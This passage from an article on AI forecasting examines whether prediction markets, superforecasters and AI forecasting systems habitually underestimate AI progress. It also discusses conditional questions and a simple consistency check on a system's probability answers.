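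Whether forecasters underestimate AI progress also depends on the kind of question. Most prediction market questions are about whether a particular thing will happen by a deadline, such as a company releasing a product, and people often expect such things too soon. Charles Dillon found weak signs of this habit in Metaculus's early AI questions. The clearest underestimates of AI progress are in forecasts of how high a score will go. The Millennium forecast is an exception, since it was about a single event with a deadline.

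Calibration is the right measure for checking whether forecasters habitually underestimate AI, because if they do, AI events will happen more often than forecast. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, criticizes calibration as a low standard and gives no separate result for AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), another large study of prediction markets, has a similar gap. It puts 42.5% of Polymarket's markets in a category called "Other", which includes both technology launches and celebrity news.

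Smaller comparisons give some support to the idea that AI is unusual. According to Open Philanthropy, Metaculus's forecasts on AI were less accurate than its average across all subjects, although the AI questions may just have been harder. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, so a general distrust of new technology probably didn't cause their mistakes about AI.

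### When AI systems forecast AI

AI forecasters can read far more technical work than a person can, but they shared the 5% forecast, and according to Astral Codex Ten, they have underestimated AI progress just as the top human forecasters have. It is unclear whether they do better or worse than people on AI questions, because nobody seems to have published separate scores for them on those questions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments mix AI with many other subjects.

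AI forecasters may make the same mistakes as human forecasters because developers have taught them the same methods, including the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption can affect even questions that are not about AI. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance. Its explanation in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites 50 years of failed vaccine research and calls the goal extremely difficult "without transformative AI acceleration". The answer may depend more on how likely such an acceleration is by 2040 than on the history of vaccines.

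FRI's experts told Alexander that instructing an AI to assume fast progress, by answering as if it agreed with the AI Futures Project, doesn't work. They said the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Some estimates should fall. For instance, if AI improves very quickly, METR is less likely to still have tasks long enough to measure the best models in 2028.

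Users could instead ask a conditional question, such as whether a policy would reduce the risk if superintelligent AI arrived by 2030. AI systems have been weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and Alexander worries that whatever caused their errors about timelines could also distort their other answers about AI.

One can at least check whether a system's answers are consistent without waiting for events. Suppose it gives some event a 5% chance, fast AI progress a 40% chance, and the event a 30% chance if progress is fast. The last two answers imply at least a 12% chance of the event (0.4 × 30%), so at least one of the three must be wrong. The check doesn't show which, and a system could pass it and still be wrong about how fast AI will improve.
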